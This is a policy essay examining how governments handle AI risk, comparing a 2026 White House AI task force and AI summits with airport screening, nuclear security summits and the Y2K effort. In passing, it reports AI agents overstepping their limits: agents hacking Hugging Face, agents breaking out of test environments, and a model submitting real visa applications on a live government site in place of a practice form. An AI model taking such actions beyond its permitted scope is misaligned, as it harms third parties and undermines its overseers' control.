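Much of the government's work on AI risk is procedural in Wilson's sense, because managers can see what their staff do but not whether it works. The head of a testing team can count the models it examined last month, but not the accidents it prevented. Wilson argued that managers in this position supervise how people do the job rather than what it achieves. A peacetime army therefore relies on drills, inspections and forms. An AI agency would likewise count its tests, guidelines and meetings, even if everyone in it wanted to reduce the danger.

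An agency's type can change when its results become easier to see. Once a war starts, everybody can see whether the army is winning. An AI accident would have a similar effect, because failures are much easier to see than successes.

### Blame and reputation

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Blame avoidance means choosing actions for how well they would protect officials if something went wrong. Barber found an example in British government files on football hooliganism. Thatcher wrote by hand in 1986, "We must press ahead and be seen to do so," and added that if the government relaxed, one more bad incident would leave it culpable.

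Her government and the football authorities concentrated on crowd control and banning alcohol in grounds. Barber complains that this did not address the social causes of the violence. That may be true, but crowd control can still prevent injuries.

In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood sorted these defences into three kinds. Officials can change the story they tell the public, hand formal responsibility to someone else, or follow procedures that will look sensible at a later inquiry. The observer who called Britain's Drugs Tsar a figurehead was describing a transfer of responsibility. An AI agency that tested every model against a published checklist would have the procedural defence, even if the checklist left out the most serious danger.

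Agencies outlast ministers, so they have a longer-term interest in their reputations. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Daniel Carpenter argued that an agency's power depends heavily on what its audiences believe about its competence and character. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. When the story broke in 1962, she became a national heroine, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers within months.

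Kelsey earned the FDA that reputation by refusing to approve a drug. Regulators with power over a product have reason to be careful, because the public will remember if they approve a harmful drug, while patients rarely learn that a delayed drug would have helped them. Concern for reputation can therefore make an agency slower.

A newer regulator may have more to gain by acting. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, OpenAI reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the hack. Critics often question whether the EU's reporting rule is effective, so the office had a reputation to build, but the report may also simply have been bad.

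### Promises on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the structures outsiders expect of them, while their daily work carries on much as before. Researchers call this decoupling. American schools, one of their examples, carefully certify teachers and sort pupils into grades, but administrators rarely inspect what happens in the classroom. Rutter described something similar in British law, telling Barber that the Home Office often created offences that existing law already covered, and then never brought many of the clauses into force.

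AI policy shows signs of a gap between formal requirements and practice. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 AI requirements for federal agencies. The true figure could be higher, because some agencies may have complied without publishing the evidence.

There is little interview evidence on whether officials themselves regard such measures as symbolic. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026, and read 49 policy documents from 19 states. They found that North Carolina already had duties in effect that let it track its own AI systems, but its AI-specific procedures for challenging a decision were only advisory. State guidance directs agencies to notify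 people whom AI may affect, but states that it gives no one an enforceable right.

The researchers, not the council members, call this "visibility-first governance", and they mean making things visible to the state rather than trying to impress voters. Council members described making decisions with the knowledge, staff and time they had, which fits uncertainty and short resources better than a wish to look busy. The roadmap also gives every recommendation an owner and a date, so anyone can check whether the missing protections arrive. Gaikwad and colleagues worry that the inventories and the roadmap may win public trust before those protections exist, but they present this as a risk to test, not a finding.

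Other plans fail because nobody could carry them out. The sociologist Lee Clarke called these "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the oil industry had plans for cleaning up a huge spill, although nobody had ever managed it on open water. The planners reasoned from small spills and assumed a large one would differ only in size. After the Exxon Valdez spill, crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Clarke did not think such planners were usually lying. They did not know how to control the danger, but a plan reassured outsiders, and often the planners too, that it was under control.

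AI policy could repeat the mistake of treating experience with small incidents as proof of readiness for large ones. By late 2026 companies had experience of AI agents breaking out of test environments, but Fischer and Presta report that most of the known attacks did not expose personal data. Guidance drawn from these small incidents may be quite useful for the next one of the same size, but it is weak evidence that anyone could contain a much more capable system.

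### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, less than a week after AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton would lead it, with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group would report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and would consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

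The task force acted before it had held a formal meeting. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but found the real one on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this prompted the task force's first "action". The task force told AI developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

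At the first official meeting, on 15 October, members adopted a charter, which set a 120-day deadline of 12 February 2027. They also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

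The task force also divided up the work. Michael took on a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks, and Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took on a working group for the accord. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

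The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. Hoefer presents this as part of the same sequence, but the agencies can hardly have written the guidance in a day, so it probably came mostly from work already under way.

On 12 November the task force discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The law that supports cybersecurity information sharing was due to expire the following month, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026). Congress would have to pass any extension, which a task force can only recommend.

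The most concrete product came on 3 December, 49 days into the 120 days, when the chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

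A sceptic would say all this was done quickly for public display, and the timing supports that reading. Trump announced the group 11 days before it had a charter. In its first action, the group told companies that they "must" disclose incidents, but according to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly required them to report breakouts as of 30 November. Kupor more or less acknowledged the public purpose in an interview for Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). He said the administration had to show Americans that it took their anxieties seriously and that AI was good.

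The same article also supports a more ordinary explanation, that the president needed to make divided agencies reach a decision. Bessent and Wiles had been privately encouraging some oversight, while Michael and David Sacks were wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition. Putting Bessent and Michael in one group with a fixed end date makes it harder for either side to get its way by stalling. Kupor thought one result might be to divide AI regulation among several agencies, and agencies rarely settle that kind of question on their own.

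Cross-agency committees are also normal. Trump's first administration announced one on AI at a summit in May 2018, as Vanian reported in *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018). Its charter, from the National Science and Technology Council, gave it the modest purpose of making federal AI research more effective. The 2026 group may have stronger backing. Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat is not yet policy, but officials who only wanted a favourable headline would have little reason to antagonise companies they had just praised.

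The need for a decision seems to explain the task force's membership and deadline, and the wish to be seen acting explains its first two weeks. The two motives are compatible. The task force may also have replaced something better, depending largely on what happens to the AI bills that members of Congress were drafting in October.

The choice of PCAST also raises a question about industry influence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the council's job as promoting American innovation and competitiveness. Deseret News (2026) reported in March that the council's members include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. The council will therefore advise on the dangers of products made by companies that include a member's own. It may still write a good report, because people who build a technology know a lot about it, but the parts on accountability should be read with suspicion.

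### When agencies prefer not to act

If officials simply liked to look busy, they would publicise everything, move fast and welcome new responsibilities. Often they do none of these things.

The Commerce Department manages a voluntary process for reviewing AI models, which has already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curi attributes this to unnamed sources, which suggests that the government was not eager to advertise it. Companies may share more when officials keep quiet, and publishing a model's weaknesses could help attackers. These reviews probably address the danger more directly than the task force's announcement did, which suggests that officials also do useful work that voters cannot see.

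Officials also let things wait. Rutter told Barber about a draft law that everybody thought sensible. Nobody decided against it, but it never ranked high enough to get parliamentary time. A theory that officials are constantly active can explain this only by adding that departments compete for scarce parliamentary time, and then the scarcity explains most of the delay.

Agencies also turn down new duties. Wilson argued that they often value autonomy over growth, citing J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years because he feared it would corrupt his agents. The White House showed a similar reluctance about AI in October 2026. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubted that existing law covered AI agents acting on their own. Fischer and Presta point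 out that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that somebody intended the intrusion, and when an AI agent acts on its own, perhaps nobody did. Kupor defended the White House's approach by arguing that fixed rules would soon be obsolete. He has a point, given how fast AI is changing, although a law can also require regular updates.

Blame avoidance can explain all of these examples after the event, whether the agency made an announcement, stayed silent or delayed, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. To be useful, the theory has to predict which response will occur. A reasonable version would predict announcements when public attention is high and the agency has no power to approve or block anything, and delay when the agency would be responsible for an approval. It would also predict that officials avoid duties at which they could visibly fail.

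Hellawell's drug targets contradicted that last prediction because they set numbers the government could miss. The December 2026 deadlines are a weaker test of it. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of that month, but the duty falls on the companies, and they would take most of the blame for missing the deadline.

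## How governments responded to three earlier threats

Most AI policy is too recent for anyone to know how it will turn out. Government work on airport security, nuclear terrorism and the year 2000 computer problem has a much longer record. All three prompted plenty of visible activity, and outsiders later checked some of the results, which ranged from dismal to excellent.

### Airport security after 2001

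Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its checkpoints became the part of counterterrorism that most Americans see. The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the phrase "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) reproduces a passage in which he gives the example of the photo ID check in an office lobby. Nobody has explained how the check stops an attacker, but a uniformed guard inspecting cards looks like security. Schneier thinks leaders adopt such measures because frightened people need to see something done.

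In 2015, undercover testers for the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), published by ABC News, reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Seventy tests is a small sample, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the failure rate would still be about 88%.

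The department's inspector general, John Roth (2015), testified in *TSA* that his testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, and that they got consistent results at eight airports of different sizes. (ABC described them as specialists who had visited dozens of airports, but Roth's office ran the tests.) His account contradicts the explanation the TSA had given for earlier failures. In 2013 its head, John Pistole, told Congress that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth blamed equipment, procedures and human error, and said his auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". The department classified the detailed results, so the figure of 67 out of 70 comes from officials who spoke to ABC.

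In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, the TSA also argued that the inspector general's tests covered only one part of its work and that the system as a whole remained effective. An attacker does have to get past other layers, such as sniffer dogs and intelligence work, but some of the other layers had also performed badly. In 2012, Roth's office found serious weaknesses in the controls on secure areas, and in 2014 it found that checked baggage screening had not improved since 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment.

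Deterrence is a better defence of the checkpoint. Covert tests cannot measure it, because testers always try to get through, while a real attacker who expects a search may give up or switch to a weapon that is easier to hide but less reliable. Richard Reid, who boarded a flight in December 2001 with explosives in his shoes, and the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 both used devices that a metal detector would probably miss, and both failed to bring the plane down. Two cases are thin evidence, and deterrence must weaken when the news reports that screeners caught three testers in 70. Still, Roth saw no easy substitute for the checkpoint. Intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 hijackers of 11 September, so he concluded that the TSA had to screen every passenger in some way.

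Visible security may also have some value as reassurance. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes the electronic bracelets that a hospital puts on newborn babies to prevent abductions. The bracelets calm parents about a very small risk, since only about one American baby in 375,000 is abducted. At airports, reassurance could even save lives if it persuades frightened people to fly instead of driving, which is more dangerous. But *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of a talk he gave, describes security theater as still "a kind of fraud". A member of the audience pointed out that it could also backfire, because people it had reassured would go on feeling safe if the danger grew.

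In a 2008 paper, Mark Stewart and John Mueller assessed which measures against a repeat of 11 September, in which hijackers crash a plane into a target, were worth their cost. The paper, summarised in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), estimated that hardened cockpit doors cut the risk by 16.67% for $40 million a year, while the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, cut it by 1.67% for $900 million. Each percentage point of risk reduction therefore cost about $2.4 million with doors and $540 million with marshals.

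Those percentages are closer to assumptions than to measurements. The figure for marshals is a tenth of the figure for doors, apparently because marshals travelled on roughly a tenth of flights. But the ranking is very hard to overturn. Even if marshals had eliminated all the risk, each percentage point of reduction would have cost $9 million, nearly four times as much as with doors.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, added armed pilots to the comparison, and secondary barriers that block access to the cockpit when a pilot opens the door in flight. In a later article, they estimated that a dollar spent on marshals generally yields less than ten cents of benefit. They recommended cutting the marshals' budget by 75%, doubling the armed pilot programme and installing the barriers, which they calculated would improve security and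 save money.

This fits poorly with the theory of security theatre, because air marshals wear ordinary clothes to avoid notice, while any passenger can see a cockpit door. The TSA also employed more than 2,800 people to watch travellers for signs of stress or deception, and spent about $878 million on this from 2007 to 2012. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that these signs might not identify dangerous people. Some of the worst spending therefore went to work that the public could hardly see, which gives the voters in Bueno de Mesquita's model a reason to insist on protection they can check.

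The vetting of airport staff, which is less visible to the public, also had gaps. Roth's office asked the National Counterterrorism Center to compare its database with the records of more than 900,000 airport workers who had access to secure areas. The comparison found 73 people with terrorism-related codes and active credentials. TSA officials explained that government policy prevented the agency from receiving all of those codes, so the cause here was a lack of authority rather than a preference for visible measures. Vetting problems have continued. In November 2026, Newhouse reported in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that the TSA had failed to enforce its own rules at about 20 airports, where some workers kept their badges for months despite disqualifying security notices.

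Within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results of the covert tests in 2015, the homeland security secretary summoned the TSA's leaders and demanded a plan. When inspectors returned in 2017, checkpoints failed more than half the time. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". If the tests were comparable, detection had risen from about 4% to 20%, a large improvement but still a very low rate. GAO's *Aviation Security* later credited the TSA with improving its own covert tests, but found that it still needed to address the weaknesses those tests exposed.

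### The Nuclear Security Summits

A terrorist group trying to build a nuclear bomb would have the most trouble getting the explosive material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Many countries kept some of this material at civilian sites such as research reactors, often with modest security. President Barack Obama invited leaders to Washington in April 2010 to address this risk, and further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

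The most visible product of each summit was a communiqué that every participant had accepted. Kutchesfahani and Davenport (2018) judge these documents "more symbolic than substantive" because they contained few binding commitments, a weakness that AI summit communiqués share. They credit most of the tangible progress to "house gifts", specific promises about what each country would do at home, which Obama had asked for before the 2010 summit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted more than 50 promises from 29 countries. Canada, Chile and Ukraine were among those that promised to give up highly enriched uranium, and Mexico promised to convert its research reactor to a fuel that cannot be used in a bomb.

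At each later summit, countries reported what they had done to fulfil their national pledges, or "gifts", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. All 53 participating countries made at least one such pledge. From 2012, groups of countries also offered "gift baskets", which were joint pledges on subjects such as smuggling or the security of radioactive sources.

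The gift system let willing governments go further on their own than a consensus text, which can include only what the most reluctant government will accept. It also put politicians' wish to be seen acting to good use. A president with nothing to announce would look bad next to one who had just shipped out enough uranium for a bomb, and a president who returned two years later without having kept a pledge might look worse. Ukraine and Mexico both finished removing their highly enriched uranium in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Ten years later, Russian shelling hit a research institute in Kharkiv that had held some of Ukraine's uranium.

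Obama said in 2016 that countries had made about 260 commitments and carried out three-quarters of them, and that more than a dozen countries had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium and plutonium. As a host, he was not an ideal judge of the results, but outside groups also tracked them. The Arms Control Association (2015) assessed progress on the joint statements, and its final report (Arms Control Association, 2018) profiled each participating country.

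The share of promises kept is a weak measure, because it gives a training course the same weight as the removal of enough uranium for several bombs. A more useful measure is how many countries still have at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, tracks in an index. The number fell from 32 in 2012 to 25 in 2014, 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018, and was still 22 in 2023.

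The summits were not the only cause of the fall. The United States had been helping countries convert reactors and return uranium for years before 2010. Russia closed its last plutonium production reactor in the week of the first summit, but had agreed to do so long before. The end of the summits also may not fully explain the levelling off after 2018, since the remaining countries include every nuclear-armed state, and those were never going to hand over their material. Still, seven countries dropping off the list in two years is fast, and the timing of several removals suggests that an approaching summit made officials act sooner.

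Because the gifts were voluntary, a government could avoid giving any that mattered. The summits largely left out military stocks, which hold most of the world's weapons-usable material. After the 2014 summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that many countries with large amounts of material had stayed out of key gift baskets and that there was still no global standard for how secure the material should be. It noted that the White House, which had started the summits, was proposing to cut funding for its own nuclear security programmes. Great-power rivalry also limited the summits, and Russia boycotted the last one.

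The organisers tried to keep the work going after the summits ended in 2016. China and India joined 36 other countries in an initiative to meet the intent of international security principles, and officials set up a contact group to meet every year, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security*. But leaders no longer had a deadline for making new commitments and accounting for old ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2020 index found that progress on security had slowed considerably. Other fields copied the summits' gift baskets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* cites the Global Health Security Agenda, an effort to prepare countries for epidemics, which adopted them under the name "action packages".

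### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension, reject a valid payment or stop working. Fixing them was tedious because technicians had to list every system, read through the code, repair it, and test it with the clock set forward.

The best-known public pressure on American agencies came from Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman who began giving them letter grades in 1996. According to Route Fifty's *4 agencies earn A's on 2000 report card* (1996), his staff learned that the Department of Energy had begun to react only in the week after his survey arrived. In March 1998 Horn gave the government as a whole a D- and failed five agencies (Government Executive, 1998). By November 1999 the average was B+ (Government Executive, 1999).

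Agencies' repairs progressed as their grades improved. The White House budget office reported that 21% of critical systems at the 24 main departments and agencies were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). The Department of Energy told GAO that the report cards had caught senior managers' attention and motivated them. Some of this praise may be politeness, since GAO addressed its report to Horn, but the department's sudden interest in 1996 also suggests that the report cards had this effect.

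Horn's grades could improve without the danger shrinking. Government Executive's *Agencies' systems pass Y2K test, but programs fail* (1999) reported that 14 of 24 agencies got an A or A- in June 1999, but the programmes their computers served were not ready. A food stamp payment, for example, also depends on a state government's computers. Horn then drew attention to the programmes too, and in November he announced that 18 were still not ready, with 40 days to go. An agency could also have improved its percentage by reclassifying a troublesome system as non-critical.

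Auditors made this kind of cheating harder. The Defense Department's inspector general and internal auditors issued more than 200 reports on the department's progress, and GAO published over 160 reports and testimonies on progress across the government. In January 1998, GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no complete list of its critical systems and no schedule for repairing them. The FAA then set up a central office for the work and had made excellent progress by September 1999.

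Britain published "traffic lights" showing how ready each essential service was for the Y2K bug. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) says departments had to check more than 300,000 critical systems. The Ministry of Defence reported that 35% of its systems needed fixing and 18% needed major work. Ministers could not postpone the date, and the government's report stressed that the project "could not - and did not - come in late".

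International meetings also helped. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations event on the problem in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who led the American effort, thought that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting in June 1999, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort by then, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The delegates left with a specific task and about six months to complete it.

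When the date arrived, very little happened. The Pentagon temporarily could not process data from one of its intelligence satellite systems, and warning systems for dangerous winds failed at eight sites for about two hours. Americans had spent about $100 billion, and many began to wonder whether the problem had ever been real.

The Australian economist John Quiggin had doubted the Y2K effort beforehand. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that governments should have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and fixed the others only if they failed. His best evidence is Italy, which did far less than the English-speaking countries and had no serious trouble. Its official body on the problem first met in February 1999. Most American small businesses that had not prepared were also fine.

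The Senate committee judged the spending justified but found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that late starters had used American tools and experience, worked hard in the last two months, or set their clocks back. Quiggin replies that, if so, Australia could also have waited and copied others. That is fair advice for Australia, but some country had to do the work first, and the United States had more old computers at risk than any other.

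A report about Medicare, the American health programme for older people, may be the most informative evidence. After the rollover, Medicare's contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from healthcare providers that had not upgraded their systems. So the fault was real, and unrepaired systems did fail. But the contractors could return the claims for correction, which is what Quiggin's policy of fixing systems after they failed would have meant in practice.

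Forecasts of failures in embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and factory equipment, were much too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail. Tests in late 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. This supports Quiggin's view that governments checked far too much, but much of that checking was how people learned the rate was so low. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research firm IDC estimated hype had cost the world $70 billion. That is about 22% of the $320 billion IDC thought the world had spent. Quiggin, by contrast, thinks most of the money was wasted.

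Quiggin attributes the excess to one-sided blame. Officials who proposed waiting for failures would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a breakdown, while those who repaired everything were safe because a quiet New Year would look like success. The National Academies found the same caution in the US Air Force, where people could not quantify the risk and some organisations cut their tolerance for it to zero. Blame avoidance is often used to explain empty gestures, but in this case it led to real repairs, and probably more than were needed.

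No government tried seriously to find out afterwards which Y2K repairs had been worth making. The programme cost Australia an estimated A$12 billion, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. Quiggin observes in *Y2K* that, twenty-five years on, hardly anyone has changed their mind. Readers who had done the repairs disputed his account, and one described faults in the software of laboratories that handle medical tests for millions of patients. Quiggin accepted that fixing such systems had been worthwhile, but objected to spending the same effort on microwave ovens.

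Research on disasters suggests that voters can reward prevention only if they know about it. In this case everyone knew about it, but many still doubted its value because nobody could show what would have happened without it. Governments could have tested this cheaply by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems alone and counting how many failed, which would have settled much of the argument.

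### What separates the cases

Three differences probably explain much of why the computer repairs got done, the removal of nuclear material went well for a while, and airport screening stayed poor.

| Condition | Airport checkpoints | Nuclear Security Summits | Year 2000 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A countable task | Only partly, because nobody can count deterred attackers | Yes for removing material, less so for guarding it | Yes, a list of systems to repair |
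| A deadline set by the problem | None | No, the next summit served as one until 2016 | 1 January 2000 |
| Independent checking | Frequent, but with secret results | Outside groups, relying partly on what governments reported | Auditors and Congress, mostly in public |

Independent audits alone did not fix airport screening. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) counted eight covert testing audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004, yet checkpoints still failed most of their tests in 2017. Secrecy was partly to blame, because voters could not hold officials accountable for results they never saw, although publishing the details would have helped attackers. The TSA also had no deadline for passing the tests.

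Counting also helps less when the threat adapts. The TSA had a harder job than the technicians because terrorists, unlike date faults, adapt, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole difference to incentives.

Governments can more easily escape deadlines they set for themselves. Ministers dropped most of Hellawell's drug targets six years before the due date. The summits' deadlines worked as long as presidents kept attending. The AI companies' December deadline for hiring auditors has the same weakness, because the task force and the companies chose the date and can change it.

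The conditions help explain whether a job gets done more than whether it is worth doing. The year 2000 problem met all of them, and governments still spent a great deal on repairs they could have skipped. Governments also had an advantage that they lack in AI policy, because no industry stood to lose from fixing the dates and no country feared that a rival would get ahead by not fixing them.

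## How AI summits are designed and what they announce

The Nuclear Security Summits achieved the most when leaders had to bring a promise and report on it two years later. AI summits have many of the same features, including a host, a fixed date and a text for governments to sign. But none of the declarations from the four main AI summits lists what each country will do at home, so the results depend much more on what the host wants.

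### What the host wants

A minister whose country hosts a summit has to justify the cost at home. In September 2026 Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department is preparing the 2027 summit in Geneva, told a forum in Bern that its most important aim was to show that Switzerland "offers the best basis for investing in AI projects", according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's formal announcement a month earlier, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), was more balanced. The Council gave two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, and put the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million. It also promised that sponsors would have no influence over the agenda or the political outcomes.

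A host country can legitimately want investment from an AI summit, and one that hopes for prestige has a reason to appoint good people to work on it. Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025. But the host largely decides what the summit discusses, and the next host will have different aims.

Britain's aims in 2023 were narrow. Two months before the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak's government published five objectives, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) repeats. Four concerned the safety of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the fifth was to show the good that safe AI could do. Britain also used the summit to promote its new AI Safety Institute as the world's first. South Korea, which ran the next summit jointly with Britain in May 2024,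 added innovation and inclusivity to safety as aims.

France then renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover innovation and economic opportunity, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took part. India called its event the AI Impact Summit. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), the summit showed India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China.

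### The date, the guests and the months before

A summit's fixed date makes governments and companies finish their work. In the week before the Bletchley summit, Britain published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October, Sunak gave a speech on the 26th, and on the 27th the government issued a set of safety practices and seven companies published their safety policies. The companies would probably have taken longer without the summit. The timing also suits a government that wants a week of headlines, and it left participants only a few days to read the documents before they met on 1 November.

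About 150 people attended Bletchley, few enough for roundtable discussions among ministers, company heads and academics. At Seoul, the leaders met by video and only the ministers met in person, according to China Daily. A video call gives politicians few photo opportunities, yet Seoul produced the most detailed text on severe risks of any summit in the series. New Delhi, by contrast, hosted heads of state, technology executives and policymakers for five days in February 2026, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). A large guest list lets a host claim wide support but makes it harder for participants to argue with one another.

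Much of the real discussion takes place in preparatory talks, which get almost no coverage. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, reports that a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months before the Paris summit. The co-chairs, an Indian and a French official, wanted to find points of consensus and map what AI governance had to cover, from technical standards to safety frameworks. Such a map counts as an output, though it may not have changed anybody's policy. But the seven months gave officials from different countries time to learn what the others would accept, which they could hardly have done in two days in Paris.

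### A text that is finished before the summit opens

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, EU officials circulated the statement that participants were due to adopt. The version in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) begins with "Participants from XX countries" and already reports what the summit "has highlighted" and what participants "have discussed", including energy.

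India's declaration was just as close to finished before its summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February that leaves the number of countries blank and lists the signatories as A, B and C. The final version, in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), differs in spelling, punctuation and grammar, and omits the number of countries. At Bletchley, governments agreed to the declaration on the first of the summit's two days.

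There are good reasons to settle a summit's text in the months beforehand. Diplomats have to clear every sentence with their capitals, and a leader who improvises can do real damage. But it means that the speeches and panels had almost no chance of changing what governments signed, and that anyone judging a summit by its text is judging the negotiations that came before it.

A host also wants a long list of signatures, because the number is easy to report and the absence of a major power is embarrassing. The simplest way to get more signatures is to remove whatever the most reluctant government dislikes. India was very successful at getting signatures. The embassy lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, 89 in total. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 the day after the summit closed, and Vikaspedia's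 *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The signatories include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

Even countries hostile to each other could sign because the text committed them to so little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a few pages. Governments "take note" of six initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that stops short of approval. They recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for security, but no government commits to do anything by a set date.

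At the Paris summit, France kept wording that the United States disliked, and the United States refused to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted on no references to existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The French text does not mention existential risk, but it refers to the UN and promises work on AI's energy use. Many observers attributed the US refusal partly to the language on diversity and inclusion. Britain and several other countries that had been at Bletchley also refused to sign.

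Britain said it did not sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions of national security. If that was the reason, it counts against the idea that governments will sign anything to look active. But a year later Britain signed the Delhi declaration, which is vaguer on both points, and that is hard to reconcile with its explanation. A wish not to break with Washington would explain both decisions better, although Britain has not given that as its reason.

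### From extreme risks to investment

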